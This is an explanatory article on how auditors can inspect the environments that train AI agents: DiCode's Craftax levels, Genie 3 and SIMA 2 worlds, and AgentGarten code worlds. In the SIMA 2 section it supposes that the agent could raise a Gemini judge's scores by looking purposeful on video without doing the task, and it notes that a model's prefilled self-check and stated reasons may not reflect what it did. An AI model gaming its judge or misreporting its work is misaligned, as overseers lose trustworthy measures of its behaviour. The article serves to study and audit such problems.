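| Model chooses goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| No parent level and no information on performance | 41.12 |

DiCode lost most of its advantage when the model could choose only the goals. The starting conditions and the 12 settings therefore account for much of the improvement, and both are written out in every level for a reader to see. Choosing parents at random lowered the average by only about two points, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%.

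The last version did no better than ordinary training. Mitsides and colleagues summarize this on their project page by saying that all gains are lost without feedback on the agent's performance. But this version also removed the parent's description and told the model to pick a skill at random, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the success rates from the effect of building on an earlier level.

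### Level 112 and its child

The online archives contain each level's description, the model's reasoning, the Python code and the agent's performance. Mitsides and colleagues also print four levels in full in their paper, including level 112 and one of its children, level 143. Both levels require the agent to make iron armor and go down to the dungeon.

| | Level 112 | Level 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and coal carried at the start | 3 of each | none |
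| Wood and stone carried at the start | none | 5 of each |
| Pickaxe | stone | wood |
| Crafting table and furnace | within two squares of the agent | none |
| Iron ore | four extra blocks nearby | natural deposits only |
| Melee monsters | 0.3 times the normal rate | normal rate |
| Ranged monsters | 0.1 times the normal rate | 0.5 times the normal rate |
| Achievements required | 2 | 6 |

In level 112, the agent starts with the exact ingredients for iron armor, almost beside the table and furnace. It can make the armor after a step or two and then only has to find the ladder. The extra iron blocks don't help with the goal, because the agent already has all the iron it needs.

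Level 143 removes nearly all of this help. Finding coal and iron and placing the table and furnace become part of the goal. From the rules of Craftax, a reader can work out what the agent has to do:

1. Place a crafting table, which uses two of its five pieces of wood.
2. Make a stone pickaxe with one wood and one stone, because a wooden pickaxe can't mine iron.
3. Find and mine three iron and three coal.
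4. Place a furnace near a crafting table and make the armor.
5. Find the ladder and go down.

The model's description leaves out the stone pickaxe and puts collecting iron before placing the table, which is impossible with the tools the agent has. It also lists "at least 1 coal", although the armor takes three, the number in the parent's description.

These mistakes didn't change the task, because the agent never sees the description. It receives a list of the required achievements, and the engine enforces the recipe. But the model reads the parent's description when it writes a new level, so mistakes can spread. The description of level 287, a later level with a similar task, also lists at least one coal.

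The comments in the code can be wrong too. Levels 112 and 143 both contain the line `builder.set_monsters_killed(0, 0)`, with a comment that it unlocks the ladder. Craftax opens the first ladder by starting the agent with ten kills on that floor, and this line resets that count to zero. The ladder stays open in these levels only because another setting lowers the required number of kills to zero. Level 287 has the same line but requires eight kills, so there the line helps lock the ladder.

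That requirement also makes melee monsters appear more often. Level 287 sets their rate at 1.2 times normal, compared with 1.0 in level 143, and the engine triples the rate on any floor where the agent hasn't yet made the required kills. Melee monsters therefore appear 3.6 times as often as in level 143 until the agent has killed eight monsters, although no more than three can be present at once. Someone who read the level without the engine's rules for monsters would see an increase of only 20%.

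In level 532, the task in the code differs from the one in the description. The stated objective is to make the agent craft an iron sword before it fights gnomes, but the only required achievements are entering the Gnomish Mines and defeating a gnome warrior. An agent that wins with its original stone sword therefore also succeeds. The description also places the gnomes around the ladder where the agent arrives, at the center of the floor. The code puts them at the center, but the engine places the ladder at random, so the agent may arrive far from them.

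A reader can find all these differences because both the descriptions and the code are available. Someone who read only the descriptions would believe that level 532 teaches the agent to make a sword.

### How long the archives would take to read

Mitsides and colleagues report 75 rounds of level writing per run, each with about seven working levels. That implies about 530 working levels per run and 2,700 across the five published runs. The level numbers are probably higher than the true count because they seem to include candidates that failed. Level 532 appeared within the first 100 iterations, when there would have been only about 350 working levels.

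At an assumed ten minutes per level, a careful reader would need nearly 90 hours for one run and about 440 hours for all five. Comparing each child with its parent might be faster, but even at five minutes per level, reading a run would take longer than the 32 hours of training. A program could check for mismatches between descriptions and goals, and a person with a specific question can narrow the search. Someone who wants to know how an agent learned to fight gnomes could start with the levels that list gnomes among their goals and trace them back through their parents.

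### Which levels the agent trained on, and when

Each DiCode run has only one agent, so its lineage is simpler than in POET, where agents are copied between worlds. Every level that entered training changed the final agent's weights. An auditor can read that level, run it again in the same version of Craftax, and check which earlier level the model built it from.

A particular level's influence is harder to determine. Every new level gets one round of practice, and after that DiCode may bring it back many times or never. Over a full run, older levels from the archive fill about 1,500 places (again by arithmetic), or roughly three per level, but DiCode favors some levels over others. Its choice is partly random, so a reader can't work out from the formula which levels it picked.

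Mitsides and colleagues don't list a log of these choices or the random keys for individual episodes among the contents of the online archives. An auditor would need both to reconstruct the agent's training. A new run from the same seeds might not reproduce it, because the model's answers involve chance and arrive while the agent is still training, so a delay could change which levels enter a batch.

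The same problem affects the choice of parents, because DiCode bases it on the agent's latest success rates, which change during the run. Checking why it chose level 112 would require the rates at that moment for every eligible level and its children. A choice that followed the rule might look wrong if checked against only the final rates.

Mitsides and colleagues saved each agent at 50 points during training to plot its progress. An auditor could use these saved agents to test whether the ability to make armor from raw materials improved around the time that level 143 appeared. This would not prove that the level caused the improvement, since the agent was also training on other levels and the full game. To show that it did, someone would have to repeat the training without level 143.

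### Whether the model's reasons explain its edits

The archives also contain the model's reasons for each level, but these follow a form that Mitsides and colleagues wrote. On this form, the model has to identify a weakness, compare the agent's results on the parent and the full game, and explain how the new level will help. The form ends with a check that the model has made only one main change: to the skills required, the help provided or the difficulty of carrying out the task. The answer "YES" is already filled in. All three changed from level 112 to level 143, so a "YES" in the archive is not evidence that the model kept to the rule.

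The model writes its reasons before the level description, so they could still have influenced the level, but a plausible reason is not necessarily the cause of an edit. Mitsides and colleagues write that the model removed the free resources in level 112 after detecting that the agent was highly competent. The model did receive the agent's success rates, and its instructions suggest harder tasks after success. However, DiCode only chooses parent levels on which the agent succeeds at least half the time, so a model that always removed free resources, regardless of the success rates, would produce the same pattern.

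An auditor could test this, since the prompts are in the paper and the model's weights are public. The auditor could give the model level 112 many times, with high success rates in some trials and low ones in others, and count how often it removed the resources. The runs with randomly chosen parents would also be useful, because the model had to build on levels that the agent often failed.

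## Genie 3 and SIMA 2: worlds that exist as generated frames

Genie 3, Google DeepMind's neural world model, generates worlds from text. A person types a description, such as a forest path after rain, and can then walk around in the result with a keyboard, much as in a video game. A neural network draws one picture after another with no game running underneath, and its only record of what is in the world is the pictures it has already drawn. Genie 3 therefore has no equivalent of the setting in DiCode's level 112 that a reader can find to learn why the ladder is open.

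### From a prompt to a moving world

A game engine stores facts such as a player's health and equipment as explicit variables. *From Pixels to States* (2026) describes two ways neural world models replace these variables. Some models predict the next frames directly from recent frames and actions. Others carry a compact set of learned numbers from one moment to the next, but the individual numbers have no assigned meaning.

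Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced the model without describing the network's internal design. They do explain that it creates a world frame by frame from the description and the user's actions, and that each new frame has to take the earlier ones into account. In outline, the process is

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | d, x₀ … xₜ, a₀ … aₜ)

where d is the description, x₀ to xₜ are the frames so far, a₀ to aₜ are the user's actions, and the network draws the next frame from the probabilities on the right.

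If a user walks past a tree and comes back a minute later, a game engine looks up the tree's coordinates. Genie 3 has to redraw the tree from frames it generated a minute earlier, so it uses the frame history in place of a table of objects. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call the resulting consistency an emergent capability, meaning that it arose in training without anyone programming it, and contrast it with methods that need an explicit 3D model of the scene.

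Users can also type an event while the world is running, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character. A world's definition therefore includes both the opening description and everything users typed afterward.

### How long a world holds together

Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second with a resolution of 720p. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute. Small errors tend to build up because each frame depends on the ones before it.

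Later figures are lower. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) introduced a public prototype that limits each world to 60 seconds. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reported on a Google talk at a 2026 game developers' conference, saying that worlds stay consistent for around a minute and then quickly degrade. The speakers may have been using a stricter standard of consistency than the announcement did.

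Google DeepMind released Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, to a small group of testers on October 27, 2026. The Indian Express reports in *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* that its worlds stay consistent for two minutes, double the earlier limit. In *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind promises a few minutes of interaction but doesn't state a resolution or frame rate. It warns that objects can still change or disappear, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or when the user moves around a scene.

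Genie 4 also works with Google's Gemini language models. In a robotics example, Gemini writes a plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) adds that a Gemini model monitors the scene and checks whether each step has happened. A reader can inspect the captions, but they describe only what Genie 4 is meant to generate, and the check on what it did generate comes from a second neural network.

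### Testing an agent in generated worlds

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D worlds (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025). It receives only the video frames, with no hidden information about the world, and controls the keyboard and mouse. The team started with a small Gemini model and trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, first mostly on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a function could verify.

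Google DeepMind had already tested a version of SIMA in Genie 3 by August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave the agent several goals in each world, and it pursued them by sending navigation actions to Genie 3. Genie 3 did not receive the goals, so it could not tailor the worlds to them.

The SIMA 2 team generated realistic city and nature scenes and asked the agent to walk to particular places in them. The agent had never trained in a generated world, and the paper shows it succeeding in a wide range of scenes, but this part of the evaluation was qualitative and has no success rate. The team also tested the agent in Minecraft, another environment it hadn't trained in, using 50 tasks with 15 random seeds each and checking the results against the game's true state. The agent completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories.

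Google DeepMind's public announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), calls the agent's adaptability in Genie 3 unprecedented. The examples support the more modest claim that an agent trained in games can find its way around scenes that look like photographs, but they don't show how often it fails. The test left the agent's weights unchanged, so these worlds are not part of its training history.

### Training an agent in generated worlds

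In a separate experiment, the SIMA Team trained the agent inside Genie 3. They divided the worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store or reaching a red mushroom. The agent attempted the urban tasks, a Gemini model scored a video of each attempt, and the agent trained on the scored attempts.

The team's full method also includes a Gemini model that looks at the current scene and proposes a task the agent can probably achieve. The description of the Genie 3 experiment doesn't mention this step and refers to a fixed set of training tasks without identifying who wrote them.

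The scores run from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as success. They reflect whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the results matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. They summarize these instructions in the paper but don't print them.

Outside Genie 3, the team had other ways to check success. In the research environments, code can read the state and test whether the agent has lifted a cube. Commercial games generally don't expose their state, so the researchers used software that reads text on the screen, or asked five people to rate each video. Genie 3 has no stored state to read, and it often produces legible text only when the description supplies the words, so a person or a model has to judge success by watching the video.

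The agent's scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The paper's text doesn't give the number of worlds, attempts or training runs, or any margin of error. A 25-point gain could turn a failure into a success (from 40 to 65) or still leave a failure (from 10 to 35).

The reported gains also appear to be measured with the same Gemini scores that the agent trained on. The agent could have raised those scores by learning to look purposeful on video, without finding more lollipops. The natural scenes show that the gains carry over to new scenery, but they were scored by the same judge.

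The result from ASKA, a Viking survival game, is better evidence because it didn't depend on Gemini's scoring of a video. The game's own rules determine whether a player has enough wood and whether a shelter exists. After the agent had trained in ASKA on its own scored attempts, the researchers guided it with instructions through a new game of ASKA. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

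The SIMA Team calls the Genie 3 experiment a first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model. The worlds came from a set the researchers already had, so the experiment was not yet an open-ended system like POET.

### What generated worlds offer

The main argument for training in such worlds is variety. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the earlier Genie 2, it argued that a shortage of rich and diverse environments had held back the training of general agents. To put a candy store into an ordinary simulator, someone has to model the shelves, the jars and the lighting, and write rules for what happens when the agent bumps into something, whereas Genie 3 needs only a description. *AgentGarten* (2026) favors environments written in code, but accepts that making simulators visually diverse takes a lot of expensive work on 3D models and rendering.

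Given a one-sentence prompt, Genie 3 can also try to generate the door that Enhanced POET can't add or the flying zombie that DiCode can't make. The SIMA Team connects this to an idea from Jeff Clune, who worked on POET, OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2. Clune proposed searching a "Darwin-complete" space, which includes every possible type of environment, and suggested that a neural world model could provide it.

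The team's claim that Genie has achieved this goal seems too strong. Genie 3 has trouble with several independent characters in one scene, supports a limited range of actions and can't run for hours, so it can't generate an environment in which two agents trade for an afternoon. But a minute or two may be enough for learning to find objects in realistic surroundings, and a robot's camera won't provide a table of objects either.

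SIMA 2's other training environments also weren't fully open to inspection. The researchers licensed seven commercial games, and such games don't usually expose their internal state. The SIMA Team therefore loses less by moving from such a game to Genie 3 than someone used to reading DiCode's levels would. Still, a game's developer can look up the rule for building a shelter, which nobody can do in Genie 3.

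### A door that should stay locked

The Decoder, in *DeepMind's Genie 2 generates playable 3D worlds from single images*, described a test in which an earlier SIMA agent followed the instruction "Open the blue door" in a generated room. Now suppose that the blue door is supposed to stay locked, perhaps because researchers want an agent to learn to look for another way out. In a small environment program, the relevant code might be:

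```python
def reset():
    return {"has_key": False, "door_open": False}

def step(state, action):
    opens = action == "push door" and state["has_key"]
    return {"has_key": state["has_key"],
            "door_open": state["door_open"] or opens}
```

The agent starts without a key, and `step` copies `has_key` unchanged, so the agent never gets one. The door opens only if the agent has a key, so a reader can conclude that it stays shut after any sequence of actions, including ones no agent has tried. A real game would have many more lines to check, but the reasoning would be the same.

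A person can write "the blue door is locked" in a Genie 3 prompt. The door may stay locked, but Rivas and colleagues warn that generated worlds don't always match their prompts closely. If most doors in the network's training videos open when somebody pushes them, this one may open too, and the only way to find out how often is to push it many times.

Let p be the probability that the door opens in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it stays shut in all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if it never opens, p could be small but above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

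(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If each trial takes one minute, the time needed for a tighter bound is easy to calculate.

| Trials with no opening | 95% upper bound on p | Total playing time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 500 hours |

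Many copies can run at once, so 500 hours of play can take less than three weeks. Even a small p can matter in training. If a door opened in 0.1% of episodes, it would open about 100 times in 100,000 episodes. If the agent earned a high score whenever it got through, training would favor whatever it had done just before the door opened.

A single opening in 300 trials also raises the upper limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Bringing it back to 1% would take about 475 trials in total, with no further openings.

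The calculation assumes that someone notices every opening. If a model reviews the videos instead and detects only 80% of the openings, the bound after 300 clean trials is 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. The trials also have to resemble what the agent will do. Testers might walk up and push the door within ten seconds, while an agent might wander off and return after 90 seconds. By then the frames that showed the door shut could lie outside the network's one-minute memory, and the network might draw an open doorway.

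If a system generated 10,000 worlds with locked doors, testers would need three million trials, or 50,000 hours of play, to establish the 1% bound for each world. They could instead try one door in each of 300 randomly chosen worlds. If none opened, the average rate at which locked doors open across the whole collection would probably be below 1%, but a few worlds could still have doors that always open.

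### What a complete record would contain

An auditor can learn a good deal about training in a generated world if the developers save the right things.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Description, starting image and typed events | See what the developers asked for | Whether the world followed the request |
| Exact version of the world model | Run more trials with the same network | The conditions under which a door opens |
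| Random seed | Repeat the same random draws | What happens with other seeds |
| Actions and their timing | Replay an episode, or change one action | The results of actions nobody has tried |
| Frames | Watch what the agent saw | Anything outside the picture |
| Reward model, its instructions and scores | Score the same videos again | How it would score a new kind of attempt |

The frames are especially useful for SIMA 2 because the agent learns from a stored bank of its own attempts. An auditor with the whole bank could see every frame the agent trained on and the score for each attempt. For POET, an auditor would have to rebuild the courses and rerun the agents to see the same thing. Watching 10,000 one-minute attempts would take 167 hours, but a program could pick out, for example, the ones that include a door.

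But if the agent never touches the door, a video doesn't show whether the door would have opened. With the original world model, an auditor could restore the frames up to a chosen moment and have the agent push the door, but this would show what happens only for that history, that action and one set of random draws. Reading the condition in the program above shows what happens for every history, action and set of random draws.

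Even an exact replay may be hard to get. *AgentGarten* points out that computers round numbers as they calculate, so running a network's calculations in a different order can make a replay diverge from the original. Genie 3 feeds each frame into the next, so a small difference could grow. The Genie 3 announcement doesn't mention a way to fix the seed, and Project Genie's users can download videos of their worlds but not the model. For now, an outsider's record would consist mostly of the prompt and the video.

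Project Genie lets people remix a world by building on its prompt, so a developer could record a lineage of prompts by saving which came from which. A reader could then see that someone added "at night" to the description of a candy store, but not what else had changed, because the network generates the shop from scratch and may put the door somewhere else.

### Looking for state inside the network

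*AgentGarten* says that the state and rules of video world models can't be inspected directly because they are implicit in the models' generated histories and learned representations. Researchers have still recovered some of that state. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) mainly used linear probes to examine IRIS and DIAMOND, two neural world models that imitate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it runs), fitted to predict something about the game, such as the position of the ball.

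The probes recovered object positions and scores from both models, and more complicated probes did only slightly better. Zhang also removed parts of IRIS's input and found that removing the parts containing game objects had an unusually large effect. The networks evidently represented the ball's position in a fairly simple form, so at least some of what is inside a world model can be inspected.

Training a probe requires known correct answers, however. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) pairs each model's activations with the true state of a simulator. It compares the probe's error with that of a control trained on shuffled answers, to check that the probe is reading information present in the activations. Genie 3's worlds have no simulator to supply the true state. People could label frames in which a door is visibly open or shut, but a locked door and an unlocked one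 look the same until somebody tries the handle, and the network may not represent the difference before then.

*StateCraft* (2026) comes closer to the question about the door, because its probe predicts whether an action is about to change the state. A language model tracks an abstract state that guides a video model, and when the probe predicts no change, the system skips the call to the language model. In a test with 35,880 decisions, it skipped 41% of them and was right 99% of the time, so about 150 of roughly 14,700 skips missed a real change. That error rate is low enough for saving computing time, but far too high to show that a door opens less than once in a thousand tries. Much of the same information could be recovered from the frames alone.

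Another approach builds the state into the model. *StatePlay* (2026) found that existing game world models produce plausible pictures but struggle with rules that depend on the game's state. Its own model predicts explicit game variables as well as frames, and scored 0.947 on a measure of how well those variables match the real game's. If one variable recorded the lock, an auditor could search a recording for moments when the door was open but the variable was still "locked". But the variable would be a network's prediction, so there would still be no written condition to read. *AgentGarten* restores the written condition: a program keeps the state, and a network only draws the picture.

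## AgentGarten: a program keeps the state and a network draws the picture

AgentGarten uses two components to do what Genie 3 does with one network. Ordinary code determines whether the blue door is locked, and a neural network draws what the agent sees when it looks at the door. MirroS, the lab that developed the system, described it in an October 2026 technical report written with researchers at three Chinese universities. The report's results come from MirroS's own runs.

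### The engine's two steps and the renderer's one

MirroS calls such an environment a code world. It consists of a scene program p, a simulator or game engine that runs the program, and a neural renderer R. At each time t, the engine computes

(sₜ₊₁, πₜ₊₁) = fₚ(sₜ, πₜ, aₜ)

cₜ = hₚ(sₜ, πₜ)

Here s is the state of the scene, such as the positions of objects and the progress of the task, π is the position and direction of the camera, and a is the agent's action. The first line works out what happens next. The second produces c, an image of the bare geometry in front of the camera. The renderer then draws the frame x that the agent sees:

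xₜ = R(x₀ … xₜ₋₁, c₀ … cₜ, y)

The network draws each new frame from its earlier frames, the geometry images and a text description y. The first frame, x₀, is a reference picture that sets the look of the world.

The function fₚ never takes a frame as input, so rendering errors can't accumulate in the state. If the network draws a locked door as open, the door is still locked in the program's state at the next step. In Genie 3, the open door would become part of the only record of the world. A bad frame can affect what happens in AgentGarten only through the agent. For example, an agent that sees a doorway in a solid wall will walk into the wall, and the engine will compute the collision correctly.

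Errors can build up in the pictures because the renderer uses its own earlier frames. MirroS found that 30-second sequences lost detail and developed repetitive patterns with an existing training method. Its own method, Adversarial Forcing, adds a comparison with real videos. This method kept the textures natural, although the evidence is sample frames, not a measurement. The finished renderer draws over 35 frames per second on one high-end graphics processor.

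The geometry images show either depth (the distance to each surface) or surface normals (the direction each surface faces). They leave out color and material, and they look the same whether a plain wheel is spinning or still. According to MirroS, tasks that depend on such a difference are not yet possible. The renderer takes colors from the reference picture, the text and its memory, which holds a few opening frames and roughly the last 11 seconds of video. A box that the agent hasn't seen for a minute may reappear in a different color, even if the program stores its color in a variable.

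### How a coding agent builds a scene

A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) can build a code world from one picture, such as the picture of a living room in MirroS's example.

1. Other neural networks outline the objects in the picture, estimate how far away they are, and produce a 3D shape for each.
2. The coding agent fits these shapes into a room and adds what the picture doesn't show, including connected rooms that it invents.
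3. It assigns physical properties and writes the rules of interaction.
4. It runs the scene, views it from several test cameras, and queries the engine about contact, collisions and hidden objects.
5. It repairs faults such as a badly placed object or a structure with nothing holding it up.

The original photograph becomes x₀. When the agent starts from text instead, it writes the program using simple shapes, and an image-editing model turns a plain first view into the reference picture. The shapes can be crude because the renderer supplies the surfaces.

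A person can read the resulting program and, if somebody saves each version, see every repair. But the repairs happen before the renderer draws anything. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that checks of this kind don't cover the last step, from verified structure to pixels.

AgentGarten is not yet an open-ended system like POET. MirroS built its worlds one at a time and leaves to future work the automatic checks for whether a new world is worth an agent's time. These checks would test whether the agent can solve the task from what it sees, whether a careless strategy fails, and whether anything the agent learns carries over to the next round.

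### Readable states and readable rules

MirroS argues that video world models keep their state and rules implicit, "precluding direct inspection, editing, and testing of the environment's behavior". The claim is strongest for the rules. Zhang's probes recovered the position of a ball from a network's activations, but nobody can inspect Genie 3 and find the condition under which a door unlocks. Users can edit the environment in a weak sense by typing in an event, though the network may not carry it out as intended. The claim goes too far on testing, since a tester can push a generated door many times and estimate how often it opens.

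Even when a world is written as code, reading the code may not be enough to predict what will happen in it. One of MirroS's worlds is a quarry where a wheel loader pushes rocks, and contact, friction and gravity determine how the rocks move. Someone could read the whole scene program and still have to run it to learn whether the loader can get a rock around a wall.

Several other systems from 2026 also separate the state from the picture, but some of them use a learned model to update the state. The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation* describes one model that calculates a shared game state and a second that draws the view for each of up to four players. *Marionette* (2026) represents the scene with 276 interpretable numbers and has a neural network predict how they change. *PlayGen2* (2026) also updates an explicit state with a learned model.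 An auditor could print the state of these worlds at any moment, but would have to push a door to find out whether it can open. According to *Programmable World Model* (2026), errors in a predicted state can also accumulate over a long session. Such models also need gameplay recordings labeled with the true state, and *From Pixels to States* notes that these are scarce.

*Programmable World Model* uses written rules, as AgentGarten does. So does *Magpie* (2026), where the game engine resolves each action before a separate server draws the outcome. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) calls the engine the world's "referee" and uses it to track health, inventory and collisions. In *BoxWorld* (2026), a coding agent writes the engine from a user's rules, and the engine sends boxes marking the objects' positions to the video model. In all four systems, a person could look up the reason for an outcome, such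 as a door staying shut.

### An open gap that looks like a wall

Suppose an agent has to find a way into a walled room. There is a gap in the east wall, and the program has it open. From where the agent stands, the gap is only a few pixels wide, and the renderer draws an unbroken wall. (The episode is invented.)

| Time | State log | Frame | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 s | Gap open, agent facing it | Unbroken wall | Turns left |
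| 30 s | Gap open, agent at the north wall | Unbroken wall | Turns left again |
| 60 s | Gap open, agent outside | Unbroken wall | None, time runs out |

Every entry in the state log is correct. An auditor with only the log would conclude that the agent looked straight at an open gap and ignored it, and might look for a flaw in its goals. The frame from the twelfth second shows that the agent acted sensibly on what it saw, so the renderer needs fixing. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes code as executable and inspectable but does not count raw perception as code. A complete record of a code world therefore includes the frames as well as the program and the state.

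This could happen when AgentGarten shrinks each geometry image to a quarter of its width and height, which it does to save computation before the renderer uses the image. MirroS warns that the shrinking can remove narrow gaps and thin structures. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake, in which a video model draws a door where the underlying scene has a wall. It also warns that a delayed picture can show a state that no longer holds. According to Fan and colleagues, Magpie takes about 1.55 seconds to respond to a player, so an auditor would also need to know when each frame reached the screen. MirroS mostly avoids the delay problem in its four smaller worlds, where the simulation pauses while the agent thinks.

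For an auditor, saving the video is simpler than saving only the state log and redrawing the frames later. The rounding differences that could spoil a replay in Genie 3 affect this renderer too. When MirroS recomputed sequences in a different order during training, the results differed from the originals by about 4%, but they matched bit for bit when it kept the order the same. Redrawing the agent's exact view would therefore take the same renderer, settings and random numbers, and probably the same hardware.

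MirroS acknowledges that the frames may not match the state perfectly, but it doesn't measure how often they differ. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AnyGameRenderer* for a different renderer, which turns crude game footage into polished video. They tested it on 59 clips with 753 characters and other objects, and used a detection program to compare the output with the true positions. About 20% of the objects never appeared in the output. The detector missed only 0.7% of objects in the original, correctly rendered videos, so its errors explain little of the 20%, unless it has more trouble with the generated videos' unfamiliar styles. The renderer also missed 16 of the 75 moments when a group of objects grew.

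No objects went missing in the 11 clips made with Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine, but 23.5% did in games that coding agents had written. These figures can't be applied to AgentGarten, because Liu and colleagues' renderer takes ordinary video instead of depth or normals, but they show that such mismatches can be common.

A code world at least makes the mismatch measurable because, as Fan and colleagues note, the program holds the intended state at every step, and each frame can be compared with that state. An auditor could estimate depth from the generated frame, compare it with the engine's depth image, and flag the twelfth second for a person to look at. This check would not work for Genie 3, which has no engine depth image to compare with.

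### Hide-and-seek in ten rounds

MirroS tested learning in a version of hide-and-seek, a game OpenAI used in a well-known 2019 study. One hider arranges panels and ramps, and then one seeker takes its turn. Both are pretrained agents based on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model. They see first-person frames from the renderer, act by writing short Python programs, and never receive coordinates.

The agents' weights stay fixed. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker review their own programs and frames, work out what went wrong, and add short notes to a playbook. Each note is a text file with one lesson, sometimes with code. The agents in the next round receive these notes, so anything they learn from earlier rounds is in text that a person can also read.

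By round 4, hiders were building a shelter from panels, and by round 10, seekers had used a ramp to cross a wall. One seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. MirroS compares these milestones with the 2019 study, and its summary contrasts "just 4 rounds" with millions for conventional reinforcement learning.

| | OpenAI's 2019 agents, as MirroS describes them | AgentGarten's agents |
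|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Pretrained language model |
| What they observe | State of the objects | Generated first-person frames |
| What practice changes | Weights | Written notes |
| First shelters | About 25 million episodes | Round 4, at most 20 games |
| First ramp crossings | About 100 million episodes | Round 10, at most 50 games |

The two columns measure different kinds of learning. The 2019 agents had to learn from scratch that objects move and that a ramp leads upward. GPT-6 Astra started with knowledge of ramps and shelters, and its training data may well have included accounts of the 2019 experiment. MirroS also says in the body of the report that the numbers are not a direct ratio of learning efficiency.

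The milestones also don't show how much the playbooks helped. MirroS reports no agents that played the same games without notes, and it gives the rounds in which the behaviors appeared but not how often they occurred. If a seeker with no playbook used a ramp successfully in only 3% of games, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 games would be

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The experiment does show that a pretrained model can carry out these strategies from generated pictures alone, which is harder than knowing about them.

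### Four more worlds

MirroS ran four rounds of the same procedure in each of four other worlds. In the first, an agent tries to keep a dog engaged for 60 seconds. In the second, two cars have to swap ends of a one-lane bridge. In the third, two dogs herd four sheep into a pen. The fourth is the quarry, where the loader has to clear two rocks, deliver one and park.

| Round | Dog (engagement score) | Bridge (seconds taken by the cars) | Herding (points out of 100) | Quarry (points out of 100) |
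|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 71 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 14 | 68 | 90.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 45 | 87.6 | 30 |
| 4 | 19 | 41 | 88.3 | 90.9 |

All four worlds ended with better results than they began with, but each number comes from a single episode. The quarry score fell to zero before it reached 90.9, so one attempt is a poor guide to the next. In the bridge world, some of the 30 seconds that the cars saved may have come from a shorter bridge rather than from learning. The bridge's length changes between episodes, according to its task file (the instructions that agents receive before playing), which MirroS prints.

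The task files also let a reader check some of the scoring. In the quarry, the loader earns 30 points for clearing the rocks, 35 for delivering one and 25 for parking, plus up to 10 for finishing early. In round 4 it finished in 329 of its 360 seconds. If the bonus is proportional to the time left, the total is 90 + 10 × 31/360, or about 90.9, which matches the score MirroS reports.

### What a playbook records

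Playbooks make it much easier to check where an agent learned a behavior. To find out whether level 143 taught DiCode's agent to make armor, someone would have to train the agent again without that level. In AgentGarten, they could delete one note, start a new conversation, and see whether the seeker still moves the ramp closer. The agent's lineage is also short, consisting of a fixed model and a list of the notes it received.

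However, a playbook doesn't explain everything the agent does. The model may not follow a note, or it may use a ramp because of something it learned in pretraining, which isn't in any playbook. If a developer used these worlds to train a network's weights, the lessons would be in the weights instead of in text, though the environment programs would still be readable.

Playbooks can also preserve rendering errors. The agent that saw an unbroken wall might write "there is no way in from the east", and later agents might then skip the east side even when the renderer draws the gap correctly. In the companion-dog task, MirroS tells agents to treat an inherited playbook as claims from another attempt and to cite the evidence for their own notes. An auditor could use such a citation to find the frame that prompted the note and compare it with the state at that moment, in which the gap is open.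 MirroS also suggests testing lessons before passing them on, since a code world can be reset to the same situation. For example, a tester could put an agent back in front of the east wall and have it walk forward.

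## What reading environment code has caught and missed

Readers of DiCode's published levels can find mistakes like the one in level 532, whose description includes an iron sword that the code doesn't require. Much of the evidence on how often people find such mistakes in practice comes from coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks for testing language models. Each task works like a small environment. The starting state is a software project with a bug or a missing feature, the model acts by editing the code, and a set of tests checks whether it succeeded. People wrote the projects and the tests, and anyone can read the public tasks. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used benchmarks.

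### Faults in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench (2023) takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a bug report with the fix the project's developers adopted. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its solution must pass the tests for the fix and other tests that check whether everything else still works.

Some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three engineers reviewed each task independently, and OpenAI published 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

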